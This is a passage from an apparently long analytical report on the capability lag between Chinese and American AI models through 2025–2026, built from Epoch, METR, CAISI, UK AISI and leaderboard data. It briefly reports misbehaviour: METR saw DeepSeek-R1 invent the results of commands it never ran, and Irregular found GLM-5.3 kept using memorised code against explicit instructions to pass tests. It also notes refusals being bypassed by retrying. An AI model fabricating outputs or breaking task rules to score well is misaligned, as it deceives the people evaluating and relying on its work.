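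But R1's interval, from 136.9 to 141.2, also overlaps with o1's, from 140.0 to 143.9. If R1 was level with o1, then China was only 1.1 months behind in January, and the lag grew over the year. Overlap alone can't establish that two models are level, though. Qwen3-Max's interval, from 139.8 to 153.2, is so wide that it overlaps with Gemini 3 Pro's, and hardly anyone would call those two models level when their scores are almost nine points apart.

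The next table repeats the daily average with different tolerances, again as arithmetic from Epoch's scores.

| Scores count as equal when they differ by less than | Average lag, 20 January to 30 June | Average lag, 1 July to 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the Chinese model must score at least as high) | 6.9 months | 7.1 months |
| 1 point | 6.3 months | 6.6 months |
| 2 points | 6.3 months | 6.0 months |
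| 3 points | 3.1 months | 5.6 months |

The lag shrinks only at the 2-point tolerance, by about a week. At 3 points it grows a great deal, because R1 and o1 are 2.95 points apart and just fall within the tolerance. The last row deserves little weight, because 3 points is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier.

In Epoch's later revision of the scores, China catches up with o3 in November, and the lag at the end of the year is also 8.5 months.

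### METR's longer tasks

An average over many benchmarks can hide a weakness in one kind of work. METR tests whether a model can work alone at a computer, mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a second way to measure how far Chinese models lag.

METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) put that model's horizon at about 30 minutes. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) put R1's at 35 minutes, slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview and much worse than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. METR tested R1 on 76 tasks, running it at least five times on nearly all of them and allowing up to ten hours and 8 million tokens (word fragments) per run.

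OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, 12 September 2024, so R1's lag on METR's general tasks was 4.3 months at its release, the same as on the ECI. On six harder AI research tasks, R1 did only about as well as GPT-4o, which had first come out eight months before R1, and it needed 16 hours to do roughly as well as o1 did in one. METR concluded overall that open-weight models matched the best models of seven months earlier, at between a fifth and a twenty-eighth of the price. It counted those months back from its report in March, not from R1's release in January.

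METR was surprised that R1's reasoning helped so little. DeepSeek-V3, the model without reasoning, had a horizon of just under 33 minutes on the same tasks, only two or three minutes shorter than R1's. Yet DeepSeek reported that R1 beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, both programming benchmarks. METR saw R1 make up the results of commands it had never run and repeatedly fail to fix its own code. METR suspected that DeepSeek had not trained R1 much for this sort of work. It had also made only a moderate effort itself to get R1 to perform well, so R1's true horizon may be longer.

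METR tested newer DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025 and concluded, as quoted by the news aggregator PulseAugur, that the mid-2025 DeepSeek models were about as capable of autonomous work as frontier models from late 2024. That implies a lag of five to eight months. According to METR's *Evaluation reports*, all three of its DeepSeek studies were done without company involvement, while most of the American models on the list were tested in partnership with their developers. The developers' help could plausibly make the American models look somewhat better.

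Wikipedia's *METR* article has a table of the horizons that METR has published. The table below takes its figures for three Chinese models, all from the first version of METR's task suite, and calculates each model's lag on the day it came out, using Epoch's release dates. It also uses the 80 per cent horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five.

| Chinese model | 50% horizon | American model it had matched | Lag in months | 80% horizon | American model it had matched | Lag in months |
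|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (26 December 2024) | 18 min | GPT-4o (May 2024), 9 min | 7.5 | 4 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), 3 min | 6.2 |
| R1 update (28 May 2025) | 32 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (October 2024), 30 min | 7.2 | 4 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), 3 min | 11.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (6 November 2025) | 58 min | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 56 min | 8.4 | 12 min | o1 (December 2024), 6 min | 10.6 |

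At the 50 per cent horizon, the lag is steady or slightly wider. DeepSeek-V3's horizon was one minute shorter than that of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and if the two are treated as equal, the successive lags are 6.2, 7.2 and 8.4 months. At the 80 per cent horizon, the lag grows by four or five months between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. These figures cover only three models, and the horizons are so short that a minute of rounding can change a lag by months. Still, the table shows no sign that the lag shrank. Each lag in it was also measured on the day of a release, when the lag is at a low point, and most are well above the ECI's low points of four or five months that year.

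These time horizons can't be compared directly with those in METR's reports from early 2025. METR gave DeepSeek-V3 a horizon of 30 minutes in February and 33 in March, but the later table gives it 18 because METR had moved to a different set of tasks. Comparing R1's 35 minutes in the March report with the updated R1's 32 in the table would wrongly suggest that DeepSeek's model had got worse.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ends the first version of its task suite in November 2025. The forum user louismegatron found no Chinese models in the newer version, so the series can't continue without new tests.

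The gap on this scale can widen quickly. On the day Kimi K2 Thinking came out, GPT-5 had the longest horizon of any American model, at 2 hours 18 minutes, a little over twice Kimi's. Eighteen days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was about five times Kimi's.

### Can a cheaper model just try again?

louismegatron used the same data to argue that the lag matters less than it seems. Chinese models are cheap, so a user can run one several times and keep the best result. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

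$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would succeed at least once in two attempts 51 per cent of the time. By this calculation, two runs of a Chinese model were enough to match the best American model in nearly every pairing. The main exception was Kimi K2 Thinking against Opus 4.5.

Another user objected that the attempts are probably not independent, because a model fails every time at a task that is beyond it. louismegatron then looked at the results task by task and conceded that the method was flawed. On tasks above a certain length, Kimi almost always failed where the American models sometimes succeeded, and more attempts would not have helped much. Retrying may still be worthwhile on shorter tasks if the user can easily check which attempt worked, but it doesn't close the lag on the longest ones.

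### CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and reported in December that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones. CAISI found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which it had evaluated earlier. The trade press had been more favorable in November, when it treated the model as a turning point. VentureBeat wrote that Moonshot had pushed open-weight models "beyond parity into outright leadership".

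CAISI's scores, in per cent, show where the model was strong and where it was not.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 26.7 | 50.5 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 25.4 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
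| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 84.3 | 66.7 | 91.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 93.1 | 82.2 | 91.8 |

On one of the mathematics tests, Kimi beat GPT-5, which was three months old. On the software test and both cybersecurity tests, it had not yet matched Opus 4, which was five and a half months old. Kimi's lag was therefore three months or more than five and a half, depending on the work. VentureBeat's claim was defensible for some kinds of mathematics but wrong for software and cybersecurity.

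The scores don't show whether the lag shrank during 2025. Kimi doubled R1's score on SWE-bench Verified and more than doubled it on Cybench, but CAISI's comparison includes no American model from the start of the year, so it doesn't show how far behind R1 was then. CAISI is also part of a government with a stake in the answer, though METR, which has no such stake, found the same weakness in long practical tasks.

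CAISI also noted that more Chinese companies were now producing models at the country's own frontier, which fits the flat Chinese scores of that autumn. Having several such companies makes a country less dependent on any single laboratory, but it doesn't shorten the lag until one of them moves ahead. The public also reacted less strongly than it had in January. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had at the same age.

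### Why the measurements disagree

The evidence that the lag shrank is the Stanford score gaps, Recorded Future's estimate and Sacks's remark. All three go back to 2023 or 2024, when the lag did fall, and none covers the second half of 2025. The ECI covers all of 2025 and shows a steady lag. The lag measured by METR's horizons held steady at 50 per cent reliability and grew at 80 per cent, and it is closer to the UK AI Security Institute's later figure of six to ten months for most of 2025.

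Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of work measured. Chinese models caught up quickly on questions with a short, checkable answer, such as competition mathematics, and more slowly on tasks that need many steps and recovery from mistakes. R1 showed this pattern in January, and Kimi K2 Thinking still showed it in November. An index that averages over both kinds of work should give a lag between the two, as the ECI does. The lag also depends on how often the model has to succeed. It was eight months for a Chinese model that could finish an hour-long task half the time, and nearer eleven for one that had to be dependable.

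The rest is largely due to timing, because people kept repeating a figure from just after a Chinese release while the lag grew. "Three to six months" was about right in late January 2025 and in August, but on the ECI it was too low for most of the spring and from late September to the end of the year.

The evidence best supports a steady lag in 2025, with some evidence that it widened on long tasks and no strong evidence that it shrank. By the end of the year, however, China's best score had not moved for five months, the longest such stretch since R1. Only the next strong Chinese release could show whether this was another temporary rise in the lag between releases or the start of a longer lag.

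## January to July 2026: official tests and leaderboards disagree

On 16 January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on a CNBC podcast that Chinese models were closer to Western ones than people had expected a year or two earlier. "Maybe they're only a matter of months behind at this point," he said (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). That description fits the lag of eight or nine months on the ECI two weeks earlier, but it would fit a lag of two months equally well. TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) presented the remark as a forecast that the gap would close within months rather than years, although the quoted words describe only where China stood that January.

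More exact figures followed in the spring, but they disagreed widely. In April, Stanford announced that the gap had nearly closed. Within three weeks, a US government agency put it at eight months.

### Stanford's 2.7 per cent

*Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that the performance gap between the United States and China "has effectively closed". It bases this on scores from Arena, a website that rates chatbots by users' votes. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 1,503. That was 39 points, or 2.7 per cent, above the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, which had 1,464.

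Stanford HAI describes Arena's scores as "Elo-like". On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(S_A - S_B)/400}}$$

For a 39-point gap, the formula gives 0.556, so the American model would win about 56 of 100 votes between the two and the Chinese model about 44. Someone who used both would need to ask many questions to notice the difference, so "effectively closed" is a fair description for a person choosing a chatbot.

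The 2.7 per cent is much harder to defend. It comes from dividing 39 by 1,464, and the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, no model's chance of winning would change, but the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent. Subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4 per cent.

Stanford HAI doesn't interpret these gaps consistently either. The best open-weight model in its comparison, Z.ai's GLM-5, was 49 points behind Opus 4.6, and in the same list of findings Stanford HAI wrote that the gap between open and closed models had "reopened". A model with a 49-point lead wins 57 votes out of 100, and one with a 39-point lead wins 56. The open models' gap and China's had both been smaller before. Open models were only 7 points behind in August 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 5 points behind OpenAI's o1 in February 2025, so by that standard the gap between the countries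 had reopened too.

The division method can turn Arena's points into a rough lag, although Stanford HAI didn't do this. The top American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is a little over five months, and the 5-point gap of February 2025 was less than one. This doesn't prove that the lag grew, because R1 had only just come out that February. But five months is about the usual lag on the ECI just after a Chinese release, and is too long to count as a closed gap.

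There are also doubts about Arena itself. A 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, argued that developers can privately test several variants of a model on the site. It also found that training on Arena-style conversations improves results on Arena-style tests. A high rank may therefore partly reflect practice at winning votes.

The Next Web (2026) made the 2.7 per cent figure more misleading by describing it as a collapse from a gap of "between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points across major benchmarks" in May 2023. The older figures are differences in the share of questions answered correctly, while the newer one is a fraction of an Elo score.

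### CAISI's eight months

On 1 May, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. DeepSeek's own results put it about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, so they implied a lag about six months shorter than CAISI's estimate.

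Like Epoch AI, CAISI borrows from Item Response Theory, but it uses a simpler version and applies it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Each model *i* has a capability *θ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

Epoch's formula also has a slope for each benchmark. CAISI's formula leaves it out, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

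CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It weighted the fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally. CAISI then converted the capabilities to an Elo-like scale and fitted a straight line through each country's frontier models. On the chart, the American frontier leads the Chinese one by roughly eight months.

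On this scale, V4 Pro has 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, has 1,260, each give or take 28. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

V4 Pro took nine of the benchmarks. The table gives CAISI's scores in per cent, with the largest gaps first.

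| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4 Pro behind GPT-5.5, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench (software engineering, held-out) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning, held-out) | 79 | 63 | 46 | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 6 |
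| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |

The result depends heavily on three hard tests, where V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points. On the other six, it trails by at most 7. Applied to these nine tests alone, CAISI's weights would give the three hard tests half the total, because cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one test each while the three mathematics tests share a fifth. CAISI would have found a much shorter lag if it had counted each test equally or left out the three hard ones. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, so DeepSeek's claim to be two months behind is correct for that kind of question.

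CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 is also hard to follow. The table of nine scores has no column for GPT-5, but CAISI had published some of that model's scores in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking. V4 Pro is ahead on all four tests that the two reports share: 74 against 63 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 90 against 87 on GPQA, 97 against 92 on OTIS-AIME and 96 against 92 on SMT. The two models can be level overall only if V4 Pro does worse on other tests, or if CAISI has since retested GPT-5 under other conditions.

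### Private tests and public ones

Two of the three decisive tests are held-out benchmarks, whose questions the tester keeps private so that developers can't tune their models to them. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden test cases check whether the new version works. The ARC Prize Foundation owns the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and a few outside parties may have seen it.

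Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, which is a drawback because CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race. CAISI had promised a detailed description in May but hadn't yet released one. NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* opened its findings on earlier models by saying that they lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption". A sceptical reader could suspect that CAISI looked for tests on which Chinese models do badly.

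But developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's questions can end up in the model's training data. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

Software engineering has both a public test, SWE-bench Verified, and a private one, PortBench. V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 34 behind on the private one, as one would expect if DeepSeek had tuned its model to the public test. However, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scores almost the same as V4 Pro on both, with 73 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 41 on PortBench, against V4 Pro's 74 and 44. Either OpenAI tuned its small model in the same way, or PortBench is harder and separates strong models from middling ones better. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

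The cybersecurity test also suggests that the secrecy of the questions is not the whole explanation. V4 Pro's gap is largest on this test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is a public set of 285 hacking puzzles from a platform at Arizona State University. Its score of 32 per cent is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and inferred the rest. On this evidence, the lag depends at least as much on how hard and how long the tasks are as on whether the questions are secret.

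### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Many users thought it could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work (long tasks a model carries out on its own, with tools), according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Z.ai itself placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's.

CAISI finished its tests on 8 July and disagreed. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model is probably the best open-weight model of its day and is about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity alone it is similar to Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. On PortBench it scored 42 per cent, far below Opus 4.8 (61 per cent), well below Opus 4.6 and no better than GPT-5.4 mini.

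CAISI's figure fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but the individual scores don't show that the lag was shrinking. Both models took eight of the same tests, and on seven of them their scores are within about two points of each other. On the eighth, CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 leads by 39 per cent to 32. Such small gains seem unlikely to equal four months of American progress, from GPT-5 in August to GPT-5.2 in December.

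The more likely explanation is that CAISI changed the tests. Its July assessment leaves out ARC-AGI-2, and with it the whole field of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had been 33 points behind. It also adds ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and V4 Pro has no score on that. The eight months and the six are therefore results from two different exams. (CAISI also found that a prompt recommended by Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 per cent, so some of any gap depends on how carefully the tester sets up the model.)

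Other testers estimated shorter lags. The forum calculation from Artificial Analysis's index had put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind. But David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios, up from three to six a year earlier.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes it as the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

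Moonshot claimed less for K3 than many of its admirers did, and conceded that it still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Digital Trends' *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI* also reports two of Moonshot's warnings: some of Fable 5's answers may have come from another model that steps in when Fable declines a request, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards may have held GPT-5.6 Sol back. The models also did not all run in the same software. Moonshot used three agent systems, depending on the test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

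The first independent results mostly supported Moonshot. On Artificial Analysis's general index, K3 scored 57, behind Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 but just ahead of Opus 4.8 at 56. K3 was also comparable to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, so K3 lagged by about three months on this index.

K3's best result came on AA-Briefcase, a private test that gives models realistic office work with thousands of input files and asks for products such as spreadsheets and presentations. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 scored 1,543, behind only the roughly month-old Fable 5 at 1,574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, scored 816. Moonshot could not have seen the questions, so it is too simple to say that Chinese models look good only on public tests. K3 was slow, though, averaging nearly an hour per task, and it cost more to run than Opus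 4.8.

K3 also took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see. It scored 1,679, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631, and became the first Chinese model to lead that list. By the Elo formula, a 48-point lead corresponds to winning 57 votes out of 100. That is slightly more than the American lead that Stanford HAI had treated as no lead. The ranking was still preliminary, according to R&D World's *China's Kimi K3 comes close to Fable benchmarks*. K3 came ninth in Arena's general ranking for text, up from 38th for its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*.

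K3 did much worse on hard mathematics. It solved about 39 per cent of the problems in the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, while some American models came close to 90 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. V4 Pro had been at most 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's school-competition problems, because nearly every model now gets nearly all of them right. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, K3 was more accurate than K2.6 (46 per cent against 33) but also had a higher hallucination rate (51 per cent against 39).

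Few of these weaknesses made the headlines. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* began: "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." It said K3 had caught up with models that had defined the frontier "just weeks ago". Those weeks run from June, when Fable 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's best model, not from the release of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, where a lag normally starts. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported this under a headline about a gap of a couple of weeks.

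In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought the model did better on benchmarks than it would in practice, and that its performance might be about what one should expect from a Kimi model of that size. A preliminary, unofficial ECI score put K3 exactly on the Chinese trend line. If that score is right, K3 looked like a sudden advance but was the normal next step for China.

### Cyber tasks, tested by two governments

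The clearest evidence on whether the lag was changing comes from cybersecurity, where the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run similar tests since 2023. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. In internal tests, UK AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The study compares open models with closed ones, but both open models are Chinese and the closed ones are American.

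UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

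The second kind is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Level with, on narrow tasks | Lag | Level with, on "The Last Ones" | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months |
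| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The "four to seven months" in UK AISI's summary comes from GLM-5.2's two results. V4 Pro was further behind on the cyber range, where it got less far than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the cyber frontier.

The lag on narrow tasks is clearly shorter than in 2025, because four and five months are both below the earlier range of six to ten, and GLM-5.2's result held at all four levels of difficulty. The seven-month lag on the long attack is well within that earlier range. UK AISI treats results from its cyber ranges, which test long attacks, as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

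UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 for the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open V4 Pro. Safeguards were only a minor obstacle, since V4 Pro refused tasks occasionally and a few more attempts got past the refusals. UK AISI sees the lag mainly as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before anyone can download a similar model without the same protections.

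The study covers only cybersecurity, and UK AISI warned that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* nevertheless presented the result as one about Chinese AI in general. It quoted an executive who said that the gap was "collapsing exponentially" and that "what took 10 months now takes four". He was comparing the longest lag in the old range with the shortest in the new one. The shortest lag fell from six months to four, and the longest from ten to seven.

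UK AISI's estimates of the lag for open models in general had changed little. An earlier edition of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, said in early June that open models might be five to seven months behind.

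Kimi K3 came out too late for the study, but the British and American institutes tested it together within a week of its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. One of its ten runs completed the whole attack, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests. The simulated network has no defenders or alarms to avoid, so completing the attack is easier than breaking into a well-guarded company.

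On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The leading American models averaged 76.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none.

UK AISI and CAISI did not convert K3's results into months, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone. In CAISI's tests earlier that month, GPT-5.5, which had existed since April, scored 41 per cent on ExploitBench, better than K3. K3's lag on this test was therefore at least three months and could be much longer. The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers could not have got the same help from them.

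### Where the lag narrowed

UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks are the best evidence of a shorter lag, because the same institute tested successive models in a similar way. The lag probably shortened in office work and web design too. K3 was close to the American frontier in both, while K2.6 had been far behind on AA-Briefcase in April. But AA-Briefcase was new in 2026, so the lag on it a year earlier is unknown.

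There is little sign that the lag narrowed on long and difficult technical work. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after V4 Pro but was no better at porting software. In long cyberattacks, the lag was seven months, which would have been ordinary in 2025, and K3 improved on GLM-5.2 but did not come near the leading models. METR and CAISI had found the same pattern in 2025, when Chinese models caught up on short questions first.

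The lag changed little, if at all. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6 was about 6.4 months behind when it came out in April, compared with four to five months just after the main Chinese releases of 2025. CAISI estimated a lag of six months for GLM-5.2 and eight for V4 Pro, but it used different tests, so the two figures are not directly comparable. All these figures date from a Chinese release, when the lag is at its shortest.

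UK AISI's four-month figure measures how long China took to reach a level the United States had reached in February. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability UK AISI had seen. UK AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. By the end of July, those two models were three months old, and no Chinese model had matched them in the institutes' tests.

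## August to December 2026: a record-low score gap and a longer lag

In early October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 3 per cent, the lowest in its series. That figure is a difference in scores on one public test. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind, which is a guess about what might happen if American restrictions work. China did not almost catch up and then lose most of a year in the eight weeks between the two reports.

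### Three per cent on LiveBench

Bloomberg's figure appears to come from LiveBench, a public leaderboard for language models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, according to Mint. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8 per cent of the higher score.

The gap had been falling for months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg's earlier figures as 6 per cent in June, 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months. Bloomberg cited LiveBench in that report too, so a switch to an easier leaderboard probably doesn't explain the fall.

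V4.1 Flash ranked only sixth, however. If Anthropic's model was first, as the 3 per cent implies, four other models scored within the 2.3 points between the two. With six models that close, the test no longer separates the best ones well. Three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

Part of the reason is that scores bunch together near a test's maximum. On Epoch AI's S-shaped curve, the difference in ability that produces a 2.3-point gap at a score of 82 per cent would produce a gap of about 4 points in the middle of the scale. Even that gap is small, so V4.1 Flash was close to the American models on the kind of question in LiveBench.

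Artificial Analysis placed some models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot above it, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The same article quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind since. The first figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch's record, in which the longest lag since GPT-4 is 14 months. The second is shorter than any lag the ECI showed in 2025. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

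### Where the nine months come from

In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware started from that estimate and wrote that the gap would grow to "an estimated nine months" if limits on distillation held Chinese developers back further. It named tighter rules on renting chips as another threat. It gave no calculation for the nine-month forecast, and no test had found Chinese models that far behind that November.

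The article also cites Epoch AI for a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This is the best-measured number in the article, which describes it too broadly as a gap in "intelligence". Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate version of Epoch's index that covers only cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that version and matched the score the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. If Epoch counted from GLM-5.3's release, the model had reached the American level of January or February 2026.

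So measurements support at most six or seven of the nine months, and only in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's July figure for GLM-5.2 in that field was four to seven months. The two studies used different tests, so they don't show that the lag grew, but they also give no sign that it was still shrinking.

Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found something similar when it tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multistage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models go through the same progression, starting with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That suggests a lag of about eight months, although Irregular didn't calculate one.

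Irregular also checked how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model benefited from code it had reconstructed from memory. It kept using such code even when the instructions forbade it. A high score on a test like this may therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar code. Irregular had also seen closed models draw on memorised code, so the problem isn't limited to the Chinese side of the comparison.

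A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

Tom's Hardware added that the release of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, had probably widened the six-to-seven-month gap. This confuses a score gap with a lag. A new American model lengthens the lag only if Chinese developers then take longer than usual to match it.

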